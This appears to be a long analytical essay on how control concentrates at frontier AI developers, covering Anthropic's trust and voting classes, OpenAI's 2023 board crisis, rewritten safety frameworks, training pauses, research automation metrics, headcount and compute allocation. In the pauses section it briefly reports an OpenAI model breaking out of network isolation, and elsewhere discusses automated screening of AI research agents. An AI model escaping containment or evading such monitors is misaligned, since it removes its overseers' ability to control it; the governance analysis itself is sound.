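The trust is harder to check. It chooses its own trustees, but "in consultation with Anthropic", which gives the company some say over who oversees it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. On 7 October, loops found no such provision in the certificate and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The prospectus adds employee shares, called Class E. According to Mowshowitz, these vote on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock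 that staff have pledged to charity. He concludes that the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, in which case they may no longer need outside investors to agree.

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of the board. That status exempts the company from an ordinary independence rule, so its president can sit on the nominating committee.

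Anthropic's voting plan has a defence besides the founders' mission. Reuters contrasts the plan with SpaceX's, since seven people share votes that might otherwise belong to one. Unequal votes are also common, and by the finance scholar Jay Ritter's counts, about four in ten American technology companies that listed in 2020 and 2021 had them. If 40% of ordinary companies have unequal votes, the likelihood ratio for such votes as evidence of intent to escape oversight can't be higher than 1/0.4, or 2.5. The founders' share is direct proof that formal voting power narrowed at Anthropic in 2026, but it is only modest evidence that anyone there intends to escape oversight.

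Future changes should become known sooner now that the company is public. One to watch for is the end of the founders' share, which happens once most of the co-founders are no longer involved. KSL reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outsiders could replace only about a third of the directors at each annual election.

### The five days when OpenAI's board lost

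In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had clear legal authority over the company. Investors had no votes on it, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, didn't have a seat. Three of the nine directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four directors did so on 17 November. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples.

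Greg Brockman, who had lost his post as chair, resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but the board refused and appointed Emmett Shear as its second interim chief executive in three days. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

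The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without him. Employees could take their skills to a rival, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, was ready to hire them. Employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and that sale was in doubt if the company fell apart. None of these sources of power appeared in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation.

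OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in unusually bad conditions, so its defeat is weak evidence that boards don't matter. It had not prepared a successor, warned Microsoft in time or explained itself to staff who might have sympathised. A better prepared board with a specific accusation might have won. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended, so he could then vote on his own oversight.

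The episode also suggests that forecasters should not rely on good formal arrangements alone when judging other companies. Three trustees could probably replace four of Anthropic's directors, if the trust decides by simple majority, and those four could dismiss the chief executive. The directors would still need engineers to keep working for his successor. Staff protected a leader from his board in 2023, but they could also help a board remove a leader who refused to go. If AI systems did most of the research, the outcome might depend on who held the passwords and could give the systems orders. A board that wanted its decisions to last would need to know before voting that it could transfer that access.

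Outsiders could watch for signs that a board is preparing to oppose its chief executive if necessary, such as a published succession plan or a rule that lets a safety committee hire its own lawyers. If OpenAI's board had published a successor's name or a dismissal procedure in 2023, its threat to remove Sam Altman would have been more credible.

### Rewriting the safety rules

Boards meet a few times a year, so safety frameworks govern more of what happens from week to week. A framework can act as a check on leaders by committing them to an action before they know what they will have to give up, but not if they can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

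Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a real argument for the change, because a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But people at Anthropic now have to judge whether it has a significant lead, so a rule that used to bind its leaders has become partly a matter of their judgment.

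The rewrite also introduced public roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports, and outsiders learned of Model 2 from one of those reports. Version 3.0 made it easier for leaders to continue, which is moderate evidence that an internal check weakened. For a forecaster, that is offset by better information about what the company does next. The prospectus confirmed this direction. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does.

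OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a trial version in December 2023, weeks after the board crisis. Under it, company leaders made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. The April 2025 version kept an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations, leaders who can accept or reject them, and a board committee that oversees the process. It stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

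Both companies have made part of their restraint depend on what competitors do. This does little to distinguish them, since shared competitive pressure explains it at least as well as an ambitious chief executive does. A change in who approves exceptions would be more informative. If OpenAI removed the advisory group, or Anthropic stopped requiring its board to approve changes to the policy, competition would be a weak excuse, because neither step would improve a model or bring its release forward by much.

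Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules again after the Hugging Face attack. To prepare, a forecaster could note from the current text who recommends, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and whether exceptions have to be public. She could then answer the same questions from the new text rather than rely on the announcement. Most of a framework covers tests and thresholds, which can become stricter while the approval rules become looser.

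The White House accord of 29 September 2026 concerns the same approvals. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to adopt internal controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Because all the main American developers signed, signing provides no evidence about any one of them. They will differ in how they carry out what they signed. Anthropic's prospectus lists a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so Dario Amodei can't remove them. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would decide who sat on a similar committee.

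After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's financial auditor. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from several independence rules, but not from this one. An AI auditor whom the chief executive can hire and dismiss would have much less freedom to report bad news. The accord's value as a check therefore depends on who appoints the auditor, whether the auditor can speak to the full board alone, and whether the committee can stop a release or only receive reports about it. These details could appear in committee charters over the next year.

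### Who can stop a training run

Developers paused training several times in 2026, which gives outsiders some evidence of how they decide to stop. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It had also put its largest planned run on hold, which it then started on 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that after an OpenAI model broke out of network isolation on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that model's training run and then paused work on its most capable models much more broadly.

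These pauses show that someone inside each company can stop expensive work despite commercial pressure, but not that anyone can stop it against the chief executive's wishes. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company itself judged when to restart. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but Delaware's conditions don't clearly extend that power to a training run for a model that OpenAI never releases.

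Many people may be technically able to stop a run. An engineer can cancel a job, an automated monitor can cut off an agent, and a cloud provider could in principle switch off the machines. The earlier OpenAI incident, in which a flagged run continued for two and a half hours, suggests that people can have permission to stop a run without feeling free to do so. Far fewer people can keep a run stopped. Who could do so became more important in the autumn, because the models being trained were more capable than any on sale.

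A forecaster can learn more from how a company restarts than from the pause itself. The company with the most concentrated control might pause most quickly and completely, since one person's order would be enough. A restart that needed the agreement of a safety committee or an outside assessor would show a working check. If the restart followed only an executive's announcement, it would remain unclear whether such a check existed.

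Outside power over AI companies has been easier to see in the release of models than in their training. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw models it had already launched, regardless of its board's views. There is no comparable public case of a government stopping a training run. If a developer's leaders refused their own safety committee's request to pause, outsiders would probably learn of it from a resignation, a leak or a lawsuit, because neither the committee nor the company has to publish the request.

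It would help if each announcement of a pause said who ordered it, who could have overruled the order and who approved the restart. Companies could publish this without revealing anything about their models. Who approved the restart is a more interesting question at OpenAI since July, when the company put its safety teams under a research executive, because fewer separately managed teams may now have to agree to it.

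### What corporate research has measured

Finance scholars have spent decades trying to measure the power of chief executives from public documents, using samples of thousands of companies. A forecaster of AI developers has no sample that large.

*What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell, 2009) scores companies from zero to six on an "entrenchment index", with one point for each of six provisions that protect managers from shareholders. Four of them limit what shareholders can do by voting: staggered boards, limits on changing the bylaws, and supermajority requirements for mergers and for changes to the charter. The other two are poison pills, which make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive, and golden parachutes, which pay executives generously if they lose their jobs in a takeover. Companies with higher scores had lower market values relative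 to their assets, and their shares did worse between 1990 and 2003. Eighteen other provisions that researchers tracked were not related to either outcome.

The index has weaknesses even in its own field. Poorly valued companies may adopt defences because they fear a takeover, so low value may cause the defences rather than result from them. Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang later found that the link with share returns had disappeared between 2000 and 2008, though the link with company value remained. They suggested that investors had learned to account for governance in share prices.

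The index also excludes companies with unequal voting classes, which rules out Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic. Bebchuk and his co-authors left these companies out because they reasoned that extra votes could entrench managers so well that the six provisions hardly mattered. Anthropic's planned staggered board would add a point to its score, but only after the founders' share had gone. Someone who applied the index mechanically would then record an increase in entrenchment when the founders had less control than they have now.

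Bebchuk, Martijn Cremers and Urs Peyer (2011) used pay instead, in *The CEO Pay Slice*. They calculated the chief executive's share of the total pay of a company's five highest-paid executives, which averaged about a third. Companies where this share was larger tended to have lower value and profits, make acquisitions that investors liked less, and be less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results. A large share could also reflect an exceptional chief executive. Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer tried to allow for this, but a correlation can't fully exclude it.

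Pay is a poor guide to power at AI developers. Zuckerberg takes a salary of one dollar. OpenAI's tax return for 2023 reported pay of about $76,000 for Altman, in the same year that most of his staff threatened to resign in support of him. Shareholdings are a better guide where a prospectus discloses them. The seven Anthropic founders hold between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares each, according to Financial Express. Dario Amodei's holding is the largest, at 14.4% of the founders' total, barely above the 14.3% that an equal split would give him. If a later proxy statement showed a special award to him alone, that would be an early sign that one founder was gaining power relative to the others.

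The study most applicable to AI developers is *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* by Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2005). They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only executive on its board, or also held the titles of chair and president. Among large American companies in the 1990s, they found that share returns varied more where the chief executive was powerful, and that these companies were among both the best and the worst performers. The intuitive explanation is that people who have to agree tend to settle on moderate choices, while one person's judgment, good or bad, directly affects the results.

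All three characteristics are public and easy to record. Zuckerberg founded Meta and is its chair. Altman co-founded OpenAI, but Bret Taylor chaired the board when the recapitalisation closed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a founder, his sister Daniela chairs the board, and both are directors, so a measure based on titles would rate him as less powerful than Zuckerberg. It would also treat Daniela as an independent counterweight to her brother, though only someone inside the company can judge whether she is.

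Shareholders who own many companies can tolerate a few disasters if others do very well, but nobody can diversify away from a disaster at a frontier developer that harms the public. A higher chance of extreme results at such a developer is therefore bad even if the average result stays the same. This conclusion rests on the untested assumption that findings about share prices also apply to decisions about AI safety. Developers' share prices can't yet be used to test this assumption, because Anthropic has been listed for only weeks and industry news moves every developer's shares together.

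A forecaster can use this research's method immediately by recording the same few facts for every developer each year, such as how many people it takes to dismiss the chief executive, who can replace them, how many seats are empty, and who can waive the safety framework. At Anthropic in October 2026, such a record would have shown the trust's empty seat and the founders' new majority within a few weeks of each other, although the company announced neither as a change in who was in charge.

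## Headcount and the automation of research

Most of the people who can slow down an AI developer's leaders don't appear in records of votes and board seats. Training a new model takes engineers to write the code, researchers to run trial experiments, infrastructure staff to assign machines and evaluators to test the result. Each of them knows about the training run and does part of the work, so each could object to it or expose it. If AI agents take over these jobs, leaders can train the same model with fewer people knowing about it, agreeing to it or working on it.

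An improper plan by a developer's leaders is more likely to be exposed if more people know of it. Suppose each of those people has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that at least one speaks out is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 98% for 200 people, 55% for 40 and about 10% for five.

Assuming independence could make the estimate too high or too low. Each member of a group of five may feel more responsible than each member of a group of 200, where everyone can assume somebody else will act. But leaders also choose who stays. Suppose the 2% is an average of ten outspoken people with a 30% chance each and 190 others with a 0.5% chance each. If the leaders kept only 40 of the 190, the chance of exposure would be about 18% instead of 55%. AI agents could also refuse an order or report it, but the leaders they would be reporting decide how the company trains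 them.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Alan Chan and four co-authors offer a way to think about what automation does to human control of research. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the shortfall is the oversight gap:

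oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is the expertise, staff and tools a company has available for oversight. A company may leave this capacity unused, to save money or through carelessness. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, for example, but the company surely has enough staff to read more.

Automation can make research easier or harder to oversee. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on review. But agents produce work faster than people can check it, and researchers who stop handling the code lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If the company also employs fewer researchers, it has less capacity for review just as each decision becomes more consequential, because faster progress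 could make each new model a larger jump from the last.

A forecaster also has to specify whose oversight she is measuring. A chief executive with excellent monitoring tools and five loyal deputies might understand and control the research very well. The oversight gap would then be small for him but very large for the board, the rest of the staff and regulators. Chan and his co-authors list this among the ways automation could widen the gap.

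### Headcount, decisions and permissions

The 14 proposed metrics include test scores and the division of computing power. Three of them directly concern how many people take part in a decision.

The simplest indicator is the number of AI researchers, broken down by team and seniority. The count should leave out people who build products on top of finished models, as well as sales, legal and other business staff. Companies could easily produce it from personnel records, and outsiders can estimate it from LinkedIn and similar sites. The measure is noisy because research teams also grow and shrink with funding, the labour market and changes of strategy.

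Chan et al. also suggest tracking how unevenly performance is spread among researchers, with salaries or computing budgets as rough proxies. A widening spread might mean that AI is making a few people far more productive than their colleagues. It might also mean that control is concentrating, with a few people now running most of the research even if nobody has left.

The second metric is a survey of how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Staff would report whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The survey data is harder to collect than headcount because each company must define a high-stakes decision. The answers are subjective, and researchers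 may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers would also reveal company strategy, so the paper suggests reporting them to governments in confidence.

As proposed, the survey would not count the people who made the decision. The paper suggests attaching the survey to the existing sign-off for a training run, so a company could easily fix this by using the same form to record how many people signed and how many of them could have refused.

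The third metric is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval or with only light review. It might cover changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Companies that use agents must already make these decisions, so they would mostly need to write them down. Practice may differ from the written rules, though, if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. The list also doesn't show how reliable the AI is, and a very reliable system may need less review.

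Permission lists can show when a human check has been removed. Suppose an engineer has to approve every large training run, and a new version of the list lets an agent start one on an executive's instruction. The engineer keeps her job and title, so the headcount doesn't change, but she loses her chance to object.

Most of these metrics show automation that has already happened, so they may leave little time to respond. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and one that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated, a problem that outside checks would help with.

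### Why headcount can mislead

Automation can make companies hire more researchers before it makes them hire fewer. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI learns to do nine days of that work almost instantly. A researcher can then finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. As long as the company has enough good ideas and computing power for the extra projects, each new researcher is worth far more than before, so it hires. When AI learns to do the tenth day's work as well, the company loses that reason to hire. Headcount could therefore rise for years and then fall within months, so a falling headcount would be a late warning.

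Company totals also hide changes in the size of the group that trains the models. A hypothetical developer might grow from 3,000 to 5,000 staff over two years by hiring salespeople, product engineers and lawyers, while its core team, the people who design and train its frontier models, shrinks from 200 to 40. The last row uses the earlier assumption that each member of the core team has a 2% chance of exposing a secret plan.

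| | Start | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3,000 | 5,000 | +67% |
| Staff outside the core team | 2,800 | 4,960 | +77% |
| Core team | 200 | 40 | −80% |
| Core team as a share of all staff | 6.7% | 0.8% | |
| Chance that someone in the core team speaks out | 98% | 55% | |

A newspaper would report that the company had grown by two thirds. An outsider who counted everyone with a technical job might also see growth, because the new product engineers would outnumber the researchers who had left.

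Ordinary turnover could not shrink the team this quickly. If 15% of the core team left each year and nobody replaced them, about 145 of the 200 would remain after two years. The company must have dismissed or transferred about 105 more people. Dismissals on that scale would probably reach the press, but transfers might not, since a researcher who moves to a product team hasn't left the company.

Outsiders could look for transfers by following named people, as with safety staff, and could reasonably start with those credited in the company's earlier technical reports. Job titles are less useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many employees "member of technical staff" whatever they work on. A core team could also shrink for an innocent reason, such as tighter secrecy after an attempted theft, but fewer people would still know what the company is training.

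### Staff numbers at the main developers

OpenAI had about 770 employees during the board crisis of November 2023. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had about 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had about 190,000 employees and Meta about 79,000, but most of them don't work on frontier AI, so these totals are almost useless for judging the size of the teams that do.

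Axios reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. The cuts hit FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, along with product and infrastructure teams, but spared TBD Lab, the smaller group building its next models. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, told staff in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Fewer conversations can save time, as Wang intended, but they also give people fewer chances to object, so the memo describes a small step towards internal concentration. Meta's aim was to reduce bureaucracy, and the cut is not evidence that AI had replaced the researchers.

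Some layoffs at AI companies involve no researchers. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 people who labelled training data for its chatbot, Grok. xAI said it was switching from general annotators to specialists. Recording this as a cut of 500 "AI staff" would wrongly suggest that xAI had dismissed researchers.

OpenAI may be reducing its intake of junior researchers. In July 2026, a reporter at an AI conference asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about the company's progress towards an automated research intern. Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, which added that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Brown's preference doesn't show how many interns the company hires. Interns have almost no power over a company's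 decisions, but some later become researchers who have that power.

Meta's cuts and these totals don't show whether the teams that train models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shrunk. An assessor with enough access could find out. METR's staff reviewed internal headcount data while working at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). American rules require a company that offers shares to the public, as Anthropic did in its October prospectus, to state its number of employees if that is material to investors, but they don't require a separate figure for the team that trains its models.

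### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about automation

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

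By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. As recently as May, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, and OpenAI's figure shows how much work it hands to agents, not how many people they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents now do three quarters of the research. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects.

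Other data in the same post suggest that people are still hard to replace. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. These data fit the stage at which automation makes researchers more valuable, and they would help explain why a company that is quickly automating research keeps hiring.

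OpenAI's figures also suggest that its staff use agents unevenly. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, nearly 12 times as much. If the heaviest users also get the best results, influence over research could be moving to a minority of the staff before anyone loses a job. But the heaviest users may just be less careful about spending.

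OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for help less often. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel declined too, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. This probably saves time, but researchers may hear less about experiments outside their own team and so have fewer chances to notice something odd.

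Anthropic reported on 17 September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from almost none in February. On the scale it used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, a model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. More than 90% of the work reached at least the lower level of "collaboration", which Anthropic described as "large chunks of work under close human direction", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

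The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. But about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out, and in a month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. People can't be making most of these checks at that volume, so much of Anthropic's oversight must itself be automated.

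METR's study is the best outside evidence on these claims. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Human researchers remained in control, and most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

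METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check its conclusions. The study also shows how far self-reports can differ from measured progress. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Part of the difference may come from bottlenecks that no individual researcher can remove, such as waiting for computing power, and part from exaggeration. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

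These figures can help a forecaster set a starting probability that control is concentrating, because leaders could do without their researchers more easily at a company where AI leads half of the work than at one where it leads a tenth. None of the figures measures how many people are in control, since Claude could lead 26% of the research under a thousand supervisors or under ten.

### Figures without limits attached

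Companies could use these figures to decide when to slow down, but they haven't committed to doing so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed thresholds at which its automation metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic has not said, for example, that it would pause if Claude led 50% of the work, or if fewer than a certain number of people approved a training run.

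Both companies have thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks, but these concern the speed of progress or the ability of the models. Anthropic's threshold is compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's "High" level is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's study measured progress against a different period, so its estimate of a doubling doesn't by itself show whether she is right. Even if she is, a threshold for speed doesn't require a company to keep any particular number of people involved.

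Headcount would also overstate the human check if the people who remain no longer understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires a person to approve the result but not to understand it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. They also found that code output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This finding is only suggestive, because open-source projects work differently from private companies and reviewers may comment less on code that is easier to read.

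As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI, as in a doctoral oral exam. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Nobody has yet tried this at a frontier developer. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of projects would fail (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90).

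The audit tests whether the responsible people collectively understand the work, so a team of 40 could pass even if only two of its members understood all of it. An auditor could also record how many people can explain each project. If that number fell from 30 to two while the team stayed the same size, the auditor would see a loss of potential objectors that would not appear in any staff count.

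## Who gets the computing power

Even an expert research team can't do its work without chips. Developers rarely have enough of them, so whoever allocates the chips decides which projects go ahead. An executive can end a project without forbidding it or dismissing anyone, by giving it a tenth of the chips it needs.

Until recently, a leader could assign plenty of chips to a plan his researchers disliked and still have nobody competent to carry it out. AI agents weaken that limit because they run on chips, so a project that gets more chips also gets more workers. The leader doesn't have to persuade these workers, and they can't leave for a rival. At OpenAI, agents already work more hours than researchers, though people still have to step in often.

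As with approvals, the sign of concentration would be that fewer people decide who gets the chips. Outsiders know a fair amount about each developer's total computing power and something about how much of it serves customers. How a developer divides the rest among its teams and people bears most directly on control, but outsiders know almost nothing about it.

### Estimates of the total

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts such figures into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. For the other developers it combines any power disclosures with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. These are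 its estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because these companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing which adverts and posts people see. Google also rents many of its chips to cloud customers. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total. Its estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which may not be a reliable source for a rival's capacity. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips on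 which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its cloud customers, which might add about 25%.

The estimates are also nearly a year old, and OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

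More computing power gives a developer more power over its rivals, but the total doesn't show how many people control it. A forecaster needs the total mainly to convert a number of chips into a share of the developer's computing power.

### Research or customers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, two of which concern computing power. One is how a company divides its computing power among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the company's own work, including research agents) and serving customers. If internal inference grows faster than customer use, the company may be automating its research. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary growth, since a growing company would need more of both.

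Public figures are much less detailed. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025, and that research got a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Outsiders hear about the final runs because those runs produce products, but most decisions about who gets chips concern the other 90%.

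The best recent data come from Anthropic's prospectus, which shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. A year earlier, these shares were at most 44% and at least 52%.

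Customers' share of Anthropic's computing spending fell that year because research spending grew faster, even though the cost of serving customers more than doubled. The fall alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is turning away from customers. The research figure also combines training with internal use, so the extra money could have paid for more agents, a larger training run or heavy staff use of an unreleased model. Anthropic said that customer demand exceeded its available computing power throughout the year, so someone chose to use chips for research when they could have earned money serving customers.

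### What the capital share misses

The other metric is the capital share of AI research spending, which Chan and his co-authors define as:

capital share = research computing costs ÷ total research spending (computing, labour and other costs)

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should move from pay to computing, and the capital share should rise. Suppose a company spends $9 billion on research computing and $1 billion on researchers' pay, with negligible other costs. Its capital share is 90%. The table shows how that share would respond to different changes.

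| Change from the starting point | Computing | Pay | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9bn | $1bn | 90% |
| The company buys twice as much computing | $18bn | $1bn | 94.7% |
| Computing prices rise by 30% | $11.7bn | $1bn | 92.1% |
| Half the researchers leave | $9bn | $0.5bn | 94.7% |
| Half leave and the rest get double pay | $9bn | $1bn | 90% |

If the company doubles its computing, the share rises to about 95% even though nobody has lost influence. Losing half the researchers raises the share by the same amount, but if the company also doubles the pay of those who stay, the share doesn't change. The price rise is realistic, since Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026.

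The capital share is a poor indicator of internal concentration because developers' spending on computing is growing so fast that the share probably rises at most of them, whether or not control is concentrating. That puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. Chan and his co-authors proposed the share as a measure of automation, and they warn that larger training runs, price changes and waste can also raise it.

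Outsiders also lack the data to calculate capital shares for most developers. Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The Chinese companies' listing documents give more detail. According to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, computing made up 70% of Anthropic's spending, 57% of MiniMax's and 61% of Z.ai's. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't capital shares.

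### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-documented dispute over who gets chips is at OpenAI, which committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to its Superalignment team when it announced the team in July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that.

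According to Kahn, OpenAI reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Leaders routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

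The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping it. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would break the promise under the first two readings but could fit the third, because OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, long before the larger share would have been due.

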